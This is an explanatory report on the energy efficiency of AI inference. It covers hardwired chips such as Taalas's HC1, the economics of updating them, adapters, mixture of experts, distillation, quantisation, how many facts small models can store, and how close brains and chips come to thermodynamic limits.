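Manufacturers print a chip in layers, and each layer needs at least one expensive stencil called a photomask. Taalas says that its chip has more than 100 layers and that only two of them change from one model to the next. According to Bajic, the company can turn a model it has never seen before into hardware in two months. SiliconANGLE describes the two months as the time to "tape-out", which normally means sending a finished design to the factory. If the term has its usual meaning here, manufacturing would take additional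 time.

Taalas has not yet shown that it can do this with a recent model. In February it expected to have a mid-sized reasoning model on HC1 in the spring, but ServeTheHome's August report describes only the Llama chip. The 19-month delay may not be typical, since Taalas had to develop its whole method for the first chip. Bajic says the company chose Llama because it was small and freely available.

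Liu and colleagues estimate that photomasks for their 16 different chips would cost $65 million, because the chips share most of their layers. Full sets for each chip would cost $480 million. They put the total cost of a first version at $184 million. An update would cost $44.3 million, of which $37 million is for new masks and the rest is for wafers, testing and packaging.

That price covers new weights for a model with the same structure. If OpenAI released a successor with more layers or larger experts, the chips would need a new design. Liu and colleagues leave more flexible versions to future work. Taalas says that changing two layers of its chip can also change the model's dimensions.

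Making new chips would use little energy compared with running them. Liu and colleagues estimate that eight of their systems would cause 780 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions over three years, and that two updates would add only 14 tonnes.

### How many tokens repay an update

Electricity savings alone can't cover the cost of updating a hardwired system. If the system uses 0.1 joules less per token than a busy GPU, it saves about a quarter of a cent per million tokens at the 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour that Liu and colleagues assume. Recovering the $44.3 million cost of an update would take about 17 quadrillion tokens, which one of their systems would need more than 2,000 years to generate.

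The larger saving comes from needing fewer GPUs. Liu and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s would cost $530 million over three years, including electricity and the building that houses them, or about $17,700 per GPU per year. The table shows how many tokens it takes to save $44.3 million at that price. This calculation assumes that the first version is already paid for, the hardwired system is busy day and night, and its running costs are small enough to ignore. The last two rows use the earlier estimates for an H100 with 100 requests.

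| Tokens per second from one H100 | H100 cost per million tokens | Tokens needed to repay an update | Time for one hardwired system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (measured by Liu and colleagues) | $12.46 | 3.6 trillion | 5 months |
| 1,300 (100 requests, 27% of memory bandwidth) | $0.43 | 100 trillion | 13 years |
| 4,800 (100 requests, full bandwidth) | $0.12 | 380 trillion | 48 years |

The owner would therefore need 13 to 48 busy systems for an update to break even within a year. For scale, a billion people each receiving one 400-token answer a day would use 146 trillion tokens a year. Only a few models are likely to be used that much.

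The choice of baseline also reverses one of the paper's conclusions. Liu and colleagues calculate that eight of their systems, with yearly updates, would process 8.6 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s. By the same method, tokens from the eight systems would cost about $1.45 per million, 3 to 12 times as much as tokens from busy H100s. Newer GPUs would probably widen that gap.

The cost of an update is easier to recover when users need fast answers. In OpenAI's results, which use long prompts, serving each user at the GB200's top speed takes about nine chips. With those prompts, one hardwired system could match the token output of about 470 GB200 chips at that speed. If each GB200 cost as much per year as an H100, five or six hardwired systems would recover the cost of the update in a year. A GB200 costs more than an H100, so fewer systems should be enough.

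For stand-alone machines, the manufacturer could instead recover the cost of an update by dividing it among all the devices it sells. Liu and colleagues estimate an initial cost of $38 million for a model the size of HC1's, close to the $30 million that Taalas says it spent on its first product. Divided among a million robots, $38 million is $38 each, but all the robots would have the same fixed weights.

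### What can still change on the chip

A hardwired chip can work with information newer than its model. The KV cache holds whatever text the user supplies, including documents a search program has just retrieved. The model can also use outside tools, such as a calculator or a database, as it would on a GPU. However, HC1's small model will use them less well than a stronger one.

Adapters change how the model itself behaves. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million. A LoRA adapter adds two much smaller tables. The first turns the 4,096 inputs into, say, 16 numbers, and the second turns those into 4,096 outputs. Together they have 131,072 weights, 0.8% as many as the original. The chip sends the input through both the fixed circuits and the adapter, then adds the results.

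At that setting, an adapter for all the main tables in Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million weights. Reading them from small memories on the chip and multiplying by them would take about 0.04 millijoules per token, less than 1% of the energy HC1 uses per token. HC1 already supports adapters, but Liu and colleagues have not yet added them to their design.

The Kaitchup says adapters offer "endless possibilities", even for an old model, but adapters have limits when there is a lot of new material to learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics. With billions of tokens of new text, models with adapters of the usual sizes learned substantially less than models whose weights were all retrained, though they kept more of their other abilities.

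Adapters do better when there is less to learn. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reported that adapters matched full retraining on small and medium-sized sets of examples. Even tiny adapters matched it in reinforcement learning, partly because each practice attempt provides little information beyond whether it succeeded. An adapter might therefore give an older chip some of the skills that newer models learn through practice, within the limits of what the original model can do.

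New facts are harder to add. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?* (Pletenev et al., 2025) tested adding them with adapters to a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model in HC1. The adapters learned new facts best when the training data also included facts the model already knew, but even then the model did worse on other question-answering tests. It seems safer to let the model look up facts that change often.

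### Does human-level work need lasting learning?

The brain changes its synapses throughout life, which seems to take a good part of its energy. A chip with fixed weights doesn't spend that energy, but it can't learn in the same way.

The case of Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, shows how much this kind of learning matters to people. Afterwards he could hold a conversation and still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he forgot new events within minutes and needed care for the rest of his life. He could still learn new hand movements through practice, so even his brain was less fixed than a hardwired chip.

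*A Definition of AGI* lists storing lasting memories as one of ten parts of general intelligence and scores GPT-5 at zero on it. It describes long contexts as an inefficient workaround that won't be enough for work that builds on weeks of experience.

On the other hand, ordinary language models also have fixed weights while people use them, and the best can already use context, notes and tools to finish tasks that take a person about a working week. So a system can do a great deal without lasting learning, but these tasks don't test whether it gets better at a job over several months, as a new employee would.

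Notes are also far more useful to a machine than they were to Molaison. The longest text gpt-oss-120b can handle is about 98,000 words, which would take a person six and a half hours to read. Liu and colleagues' system, at full speed and with no other users, could read it in about half a second. Doing so would use at least 2,600 joules, which is what a brain uses in a little over two minutes.

Keeping so much text in context also takes more energy per token, because the model rereads its KV cache to generate each one, whereas a human worker doesn't have to keep rereading what they have learned.

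The chip probably has enough storage for lasting learning. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of ten bits per second, a person takes in about 9 megabytes over a 2,000-hour working year, while the Llama adapter described above occupies 84 megabytes. The harder problem is training the adapter on the right things without damaging the model's existing knowledge.

Fixed weights may well be enough for jobs that people can describe fully in documents. They look weakest for jobs where skill comes from long practice in one place, and nobody has yet shown that notes and adapters can replace such practice.

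### Chips for a trillion weights

Bajic said in February that Taalas planned to put a leading model on its next chip, HC2, and have it in service by winter. *AMD出手收购Taalas* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that each HC2 would hold up to 20 billion weights, so a model with a trillion would need 50 chips. The article also says that Nvidia's LPX system needs dozens of GPUs and at least 2,000 of Groq's processors for a model that size. If each HC2 drew 200 watts, like HC1, the 50 chips would draw 10 kilowatts, the same as 500 human brains.

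Each of the 50 chips would hold a different part of the model, so Taalas would have to make 50 different designs. A fault in one design could delay the whole set. ServeTheHome gives a smaller example, in which nine finished batches have to wait while a faulty tenth chip is replaced. Liu and colleagues estimate that a first version of the chips for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, would cost $462 million, two and a half times as much as the chips for gpt-oss-120b.

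### AMD's purchase of Taalas

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas. The purchase closed on 17 November, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). The price is about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which AMD will pay up to $1.4 billion only if certain conditions are met.

AMD plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs. 凤凰网 cites unnamed sources who say the GPUs would process the prompts and the Taalas chips would generate the answers. This would suit both kinds of chip, because GPUs already process prompts efficiently and hardwiring saves the most energy when generating answers. However, the GPUs would have to send each conversation's KV cache to the hardwired chips, which is about 0.3 gigabytes for an 8,000-token prompt on gpt-oss-120b.

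The same sources describe another arrangement, in which customers would run a new model on GPUs immediately and move it to Taalas chips later. AMD would make chips only for models that had already attracted enough users. AMD has not confirmed either arrangement, and LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) reported three days after the purchase closed that it was still unclear how AMD would combine the chips with its other products.

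## Can a smaller model do the work of a large one?

A small model can often match a large one from about a year earlier at mathematics and programming, but it stores far fewer facts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has less than a fifth as many weights as gpt-oss-120b. It does almost as well on competition mathematics, yet it answers fewer than half as many short factual questions correctly.

Designers mainly use three methods to reduce the energy needed to run a model: mixture of experts, distillation (training a small model on the output of a large one) and quantisation.

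### How mixture of experts works

In each layer of a mixture of experts, a small table of extra weights called the router decides which experts to use. For each token, a layer of gpt-oss-120b goes through these steps:

1. **Score.** The token arrives as a list of 2,880 numbers. The router multiplies them by its own weights to give each of the 128 experts a score.
2. **Choose.** It keeps the four highest scores and ignores the other 124 experts.
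3. **Share.** It turns the four scores into shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for higher scores.
4. **Run and add.** Each of the four experts processes the list. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its share and adds the results.

As a formula, this is:

**output = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + p₃E₃(x) + p₄E₄(x), where pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)]**

Here *x* is the incoming list, *sᵢ* is an expert's score, *Eᵢ(x)* is its output and *pᵢ* is its share. If the four best scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the shares are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. If those experts give 3, −1, 2 and 5 for one number in the output, the layer's result for that number is about 2.2.

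Choosing takes very little work. The router has about 370,000 weights in each layer, while the four chosen experts have 100 million between them.

### Fewer operations, but just as much storage

The table compares the two gpt-oss models with two that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the smaller of these uses 8 of 128 experts for each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes the larger one. The larger model's file size is an estimate that assumes 4.25 bits per weight.

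| | Weights stored | Active weights | File size | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 14 GB | 7 billion |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | 20 GB | 11 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 65 GB | 10 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 320 GB | 34 billion |

A model stores all of its weights, but its arithmetic per token depends on the active ones. gpt-oss-120b stores 5.6 times as many weights as gpt-oss-20b but does only about 40% more operations per token.

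A "dense" model of the same size, which uses all its weights for every token, would do 23 times as many operations. For a single user, it would also have to fetch 62 gigabytes per token instead of 5, which would take about 1.7 joules instead of 0.14.

That baseline probably overstates the savings from mixture of experts, because a dense model of the same total size would probably be more capable. A fairer baseline is a dense model that performs equally well. According to *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025), an older Qwen model with 14.3 billion weights, of which 2.7 billion are active, performs about as well as a dense Qwen model with 7 billion. Mixture of experts therefore cut the arithmetic by a factor of 2.6, not the 5.3 implied by total size, and doubled the storage. The model ran 1.74 times as fast as the dense one. Newer models use a much smaller share of their weights for each token,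 so their savings may be larger.

Inkling 2 Mini does more operations than its number of active weights suggests because it uses some of them more than once per token. It has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times, so each token passes through 48. This makes the model more capable without making the file larger. It probably doesn't save energy per token, since the repeated layers are too big to stay on a GPU, which must reload them for each pass. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the extra passes let the model reach the right answer in fewer tokens, which could save energy on the whole task.

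### How distillation works

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to give the same probabilities as a large one (the teacher). The training program measures the difference with a loss, a number that it tries to make as small as possible:

**loss = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃ + …)**

Each *p* is the teacher's probability for one possible token, and each *q* is the student's.

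Suppose the text so far is "The cup fell off the table and", and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| broke | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| shattered | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| bounced | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The student's loss is 0.95. It would fall to its minimum, 0.75, if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. Training lowers the loss by making "broke" and "shattered" more likely and "bounced" much less likely.

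If the original text continues with "broke", ordinary training teaches the student only that "broke" should be more likely, not that "shattered" would have been nearly as good. The teacher's probabilities carry more information per token, so the student needs less text to learn the same thing. Many training programs combine the two losses.

A company can also train the student on the teacher's written answers, including its reasoning. This works even if the company can't see the teacher's probabilities, and it takes far less storage than saving them. For each token, gpt-oss-120b produces 201,088 probabilities, but a written answer records only the token it picked.

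### Does having a teacher make a small model better?

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared models distilled from a teacher model with models of the same size trained on ordinary text. If a teacher already exists and the computing budget is limited, distillation gives the better model. With enough computing, ordinary training always matches distillation, though larger models need more computing to reach that point. If the budget must also cover training the teacher, ordinary training always gives the better model.

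Two models with the same design and size use the same energy per token, regardless of how they were trained. Distillation therefore saves energy on answers only if it makes a small model good enough to replace a larger one. According to this study's results, a long enough ordinary training run could do the same, so distillation mainly saves energy in training. But the study measured how well the models predicted text, and distillation may help more with skills such as reasoning.

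Training the teacher also takes energy. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours, and OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. A company that trained a model like gpt-oss-120b only to teach one like gpt-oss-20b would spend most of its training energy on the teacher. Usually the teacher has users of its own, so its training energy is spread over their use too. But someone still has to train a large model before anyone can distil it, so distillation can't immediately reduce the energy needed for the newest abilities.

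### How many bits does a weight need?

gpt-oss-120b stores most of its weights with 4 bits each. The format allows only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, and each group of 32 weights shares a scale. If the scale is 1/64, a weight of 0.050 becomes 3.2 when divided by it. The nearest allowed value is 3, so the chip uses 3/64, or 0.047. The shared scale takes 8 bits, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight and explains the figure of 4.25.

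With 16-bit weights, the model would take up 234 gigabytes, too much for two H100s. OpenAI did the last stage of training with the weights already rounded, so the model could adapt to the rounding errors. OpenAI gives no scores for an unrounded version, so we can't tell how much the rounding reduces accuracy.

Other models perform slightly worse at 4 bits. In the tests by Büchel and colleagues described earlier, 4-bit weights lowered Phi-3-mini's scores by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the rounding method, and cut the memory it needs to about a quarter.

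Weights below 4 bits look less promising, based on HC1's 3-bit weights and the three-valued weights on Loihi 2, although the Loihi 2 model also had an unusual design. Four bits therefore seems a reasonable assumption for a capable model, but assuming 2 or 3 bits would require better evidence.

### How quickly are small models improving?

Small models have also improved because companies have found better ways to train them. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with a quantity they call capability density:

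**density = effective number of weights ÷ actual number of weights**

A model's effective number of weights is the number a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. If a model with 4 billion weights scores as well as a reference model with 8 billion, its effective number is 8 billion and its density is 2.

"Densing Law of LLMs" compared 29 models with public weights on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It defines a model's density as the number of weights a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model actually has. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or about 12-fold in a year. For example, a model with 2.4 billion weights, released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral's 7-billion-weight model from four months earlier.

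If this trend held for all abilities, the energy problem would soon solve itself, because a model a twelfth the size needs roughly a twelfth as much energy per token. There are reasons to doubt the exact rate:

- The reference models had at most 0.8 billion weights, so the effective size of a larger model depends on extending a curve well beyond the data.
- The calculation assumes that the reference model learned from a trillion tokens. A company can raise a small model's density just by training it on much more text, which moves some of the energy from inference to training.
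- Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on which benchmarks they use.

The study also found that distilled models, and models made by removing weights from larger ones, usually had a lower density than the originals. This means their effective size shrank by a larger percentage than their actual size.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured progress in training instead. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. The computation needed to train a model to a given level fell by a factor of about six each year, with estimates ranging from no change to a factor of 50. They left out distilled models because the computation used by the teacher model would distort the result.

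Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a sixfold saving in training computation could come from a model a sixth the size or from one of the same size trained on a sixth of the text. Only the smaller model would use less energy per answer, so we can't work out the energy saved per answer from the training saving alone.

A model can also become more capable without getting better at predicting text. Kaplan explains that the loss from the first stage of training doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures from the same article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5.

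Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model considerably more capable without making it larger. But o1 differs from GPT-4o mainly in reasoning at length before it answers, so some of the gain requires extra energy for every question.

### Which earlier models can a small one match?

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming GPU matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in everyday use might be longer, because companies are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

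gpt-oss-20b, released that month, is a good example. It runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* describes it as similar to OpenAI's o3-mini on reasoning tests. Ho and colleagues give o3-mini almost exactly the same capability score as o1, OpenAI's leading model at the end of 2024. On a test of health conversations, gpt-oss-20b did slightly better than o1 itself. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, however, it scored 75.7%, compared with 80.7% for o3-mini.

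Inkling 2 Mini is one of the strongest small models of 2026. It solved 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, more than any other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Its makers compared it only with other small models, so it is harder to tell when leading models reached the same level.

Inkling 2 Mini also illustrates Epoch AI's warning. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that the model beats Qwen3.8-27B, which is about the same total size, on most published programming benchmarks. But in the first independent test of real programming work, it ranked lower because it read the code without editing any files, which uses energy without completing the task.

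The same article reports that the model runs at about 200 tokens per second on two RTX 3090s, older gaming GPUs rated at 350 watts each. At full power with a single user, they use 3.5 joules per token. A small model on ordinary hardware therefore already uses less energy per token than a speaker's brain, which uses about 6 joules. However, the two GPUs together still draw up to 35 times as much power as a brain.

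### Small models store fewer facts

The two gpt-oss models help show what a smaller model loses, because the same company trained them with similar methods. The first four rows of the table are for the highest reasoning setting.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 80.1% |
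| Difficult health conversations (HealthBench Hard) | 10.8% | 30.0% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 6.7% | 16.8% |

The smaller model is nearly as good as the large one on questions that can be answered by reasoning, but much worse on those that require recalling facts. It gave wrong answers to 91% of the questions on SimpleQA and seldom declined to answer.

One explanation is that each weight can store only a limited amount of information. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of a country, and calculated how many bits of information the models had stored. The limit was about 2 bits per weight, and rounding the weights to 8 bits did not change it. A model with 7 billion weights could therefore store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

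At that rate, gpt-oss-20b could hold about 5 gigabytes of facts and gpt-oss-120b about 29. Real models probably store much less, because most facts appear only a few times in their training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a separate estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database, would take a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. It also cites a higher limit of 3.6 bits per weight.

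These limits also matter for quantisation. A weight with three possible values holds at most 1.6 bits, so it can't store 2 bits of facts. A model with such weights would need at least a quarter more of them to store as many facts, but it would still take up less memory than a model with 8-bit weights.

Li tested whether better training has raised the number of facts a model stores per weight. The test has 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the specialities of obscure researchers. Across 93 models with public weights, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, adjusting for size. Scores rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. If the densing law applied to facts, they would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

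Li's choice of questions probably strengthens the link with model size. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size, and dropped about 15% because a larger model failed where a smaller one had succeeded. The scores also understate what models know if they often refuse to answer. Neither problem seems likely to hide a tenfold difference in the rate of improvement, and the gpt-oss results support the same conclusion.

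Among mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total number of weights predicted knowledge better than the number of active ones. A model can therefore store more facts in extra experts without doing much more arithmetic per token, which helps limit its energy use. The extra weights still need memory or silicon, which is a greater problem for a robot than for a data centre.

### Longer answers can cancel the saving

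A small model saves energy on a task only if it doesn't use many more tokens. gpt-oss-20b has 3.6 billion active weights and gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion. If the smaller model generates more than 1.4 times as many tokens, it does more arithmetic than the larger one.

A smaller model can score below a larger one even at a higher reasoning setting. gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b both have low, medium and high reasoning settings, and they write more at higher ones. The smaller model writes an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem in the AIME mathematics competition. On GPQA Diamond, it scores 71.5% at high, while the larger model scores 73.1% at medium. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scores 85.3% at high, while the larger model scores 85.9% at low.

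The smaller model is probably more efficient for problems that both models solve at the same setting. On the 2024 AIME, for example, both scored about 80% at the medium setting. For science questions, the larger model may use less energy per correct answer even though it uses more energy per token.

### Can a small model look facts up?

A small model doesn't have to store facts it can look up. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to browse the web and run programs, and notes that gathering outside information tends to reduce false answers.

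Tools helped the smaller model more than the larger one on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. With tools, gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 10.9% to 17.3% and gpt-oss-120b's from 14.9% to 19.0%, so the gap between them fell from 4 points to 1.7. On GPQA Diamond, the gap fell only from 8.6 points to 6.7.

Looking something up takes little energy. gpt-oss-20b needs about 22 trillion operations to read a 3,000-token web page. At the 1 picojoule per operation that Adiletta and colleagues measured on a busy H100, that takes about 22 joules. A brain uses the same energy in about a second, but a person would need nine minutes to read the page. The estimate leaves out the energy used by the search engine and the network. A stand-alone machine could avoid both by keeping a reference library in flash memory, which needs no power to hold its contents.

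Searching works best when it is clear what to look for. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease may not think to search for it, however good the library is. Remembered facts also help in finding connections that nobody has asked about. A small model with a search tool can probably replace a large one for questions that a document answers clearly, but there is much less evidence that it can do so for work that depends on recognising what matters.

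## How close are brains and chips to the physical limits?

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing information. Brains and chips both use millions of times more than that for each operation, so in principle there is a lot of room for improvement. Conventional machines have much less room because they turn the energy that holds each bit into heat. By one disputed argument, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that a conventional machine of its size could do. Ordinary chips could probably become about 200 times as efficient as an H100. If they keep improving at the recent rate, they will reach the central estimate for the brain, 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, between about 2030 and 2036.

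### The Landauer limit

Erasing a bit means putting it into a known state, such as 0, whatever it was before. To see why this takes energy, imagine a memory made from a single gas molecule in a box. The molecule is in the left half for 0 and the right half for 1, with a partition between them. To erase the bit without looking, we remove the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. At a constant temperature *T*, halving the volume from *V* to *V*/2 takes:

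**E = kT × ln(V ÷ (V/2)) = kT ln 2**

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, all of which ends up as heat. Physicists often give such small energies in electronvolts. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the limit is about 0.018 electronvolts.

The Landauer limit applies only when information is lost. If a computer adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result, it loses 8 bits and must release at least 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. The limit doesn't apply if the computer keeps enough information to work out the original numbers, or if it only moves a bit, since the bit still exists afterwards. Yet a chip uses over a billion times the Landauer limit to fetch one bit from HBM.

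### Why Cannell thinks the brain is near its limit

At 20 watts and 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, about 7 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has similarly put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limit. In the LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) argues from three main premises that the one-bit limit is the wrong standard for any computer people know how to build.

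**A reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt.** Heat makes atoms and electrons jostle, which can flip a bit. If *E* is the energy holding the bit in place, the chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT). This chance is about a half at the Landauer limit, 2% at 0.1 electronvolts, and one in 10¹⁷ at 1 electronvolt, which is about 56 times the Landauer limit.

**Ordinary wires lose more energy the longer they are.** Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiny components, each about a nanometre long, that pass the bit along and lose one bit's worth of energy each time. This gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which he finds close to the figure for real chips. The brain has around a billion metres of wiring. If each wire carries an average of 10 bits per second, sending the brain's signals reliably takes at least 1 watt.

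**An 8-bit analog multiplication needs about 100,000 charge carriers.** Cannell thinks a synapse does something like an analog multiplication, with the number of ions that flow representing the answer. That number varies randomly by about its square root, so a synapse needs roughly 256², or 65,000, ions to tell 256 levels (8 bits) apart. Cannell's more detailed formula gives about 100,000. Each ion takes a little under 0.1 electronvolts, so one multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic signals per second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt.

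The wires and synapses together therefore need up to about 2 watts, while the brain uses 10 to 20. Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. He also points out that about 100,000 ions cross the membrane when a real synapse passes on a signal, as the third premise predicts.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes all three premises:

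- A bit may need 1 electronvolt to hold it in place, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the bit is.
- Multiplication doesn't have to be analog. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally means erasing at most 16 bits, which takes less than 0.32 electronvolts instead of 6,000.
- Moving a bit has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

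Cannell answered that his claim covers only conventional, irreversible computers, which include brains and today's chips. When these erase a bit, they lose all the energy that held it. He agreed that he should always say "limits for conventional computation" and that reversible computers could eventually do better, though he doubts they will be practical at room temperature.

With that qualification, the two sides agree on much of the physics. The objection about digital multiplication is also much weaker for conventional machines. Figures in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, imply that an 8-bit multiplier has about 1,200 transistors, of which perhaps 120 switch for each multiplication. At 1 electronvolt each, the switches need only 120 electronvolts. But each switch also charges a wire 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, and at Cannell's 1 electronvolt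 per nanometre, the wires need another 1,500 to 23,000 electronvolts. Cannell's figure of 6,000 electronvolts for analog multiplication is well within that range.

Cannell's figure for wires is probably not a physical limit. The energy lost in charging a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. At 0.1 volts, today's chip wires would lose about 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, a fifth of what he gives for that voltage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu allow for another tenfold reduction if engineers can make wires that hold less charge.

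The precision of synapses matters even more. Each extra bit of precision multiplies the number of ions needed by four, so a 5-bit multiplication needs 1/64 as many ions as an 8-bit one. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. He assumes 8 because artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits to learn well, and because the most precise synapses would use most of the energy.

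A commenter on the post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* asked why a single signal needs thousands of molecules and ions, which the cell then has to pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores its weight, adjusts it during learning and amplifies the signal. These functions explain why a synapse needs more energy than a simple switch, but nobody has shown that it needs as much as it uses.

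Physicists who study computing agree that the brain is far from the absolute limit. Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, says that most biological signalling loses a lot of energy (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, 2020). Neither statement contradicts Cannell's narrower claim.

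### Why estimates of the brain's distance from the limit differ

Levy and Calvert's factor of a hundred million is much larger than Cannell's factor of ten because they count different things as useful work. Cannell counts every signal that arrives at a synapse. Levy and Calvert count only the information in a neuron's output, after it has combined the signals from thousands of synapses. At a hundred million times the Landauer limit, each bit of output takes about 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules, which is enough energy for 300 multiplications at Cannell's minimum. A neuron could therefore be close to Cannell's limit and far from Levy and Calvert's.

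The table compares four ways to measure the distance. The first two rows assume 10¹⁵ operations per second, and all but the third assume 20 watts.

| What counts as useful work | Least energy needed | Energy the brain uses |
|---|---|---|
| An 8-bit multiplication in a conventional machine, with wiring (Cannell) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 10 times the minimum |
| An 8-bit multiplication, counting only erased bits (DaemonicSigil) | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 400,000 times |
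| One bit of a neuron's output (Levy and Calvert) | 3 × 10⁻²¹ J | 100 million times |
| One bit of behaviour, at 10 bits per second | 3 × 10⁻²¹ J | 7 × 10²⁰ times |

The first two rows are the most useful for predicting what chips can do, because they are in the same units used to measure chips. They suggest that using far less energy per operation than the brain will require either less precise arithmetic or a different kind of machine.

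How much energy efficiency matters in practice depends on where the machine is. Another commenter on the prize post points out that an AI using 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts, would still cost less to run than a minimum-wage worker. At 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $1.90 an hour. Cannell largely agrees, but says energy efficiency is extremely important for robots.

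### How quickly chips are improving

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the energy for one useful operation fell from about 100 joules in the 1940s to around a picojoule in modern AI chips. Over that period, efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years.

Progress is now somewhat slower. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubled every two years. Its *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the figure of 40% a year but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year.

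Efficiency gains in Nvidia's chips may be slowing. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 16-bit operation took 14.1 picojoules on the P100 in 2016, 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. Efficiency therefore rose 11-fold in the first four years but only threefold, or about 31% a year, in the next four.

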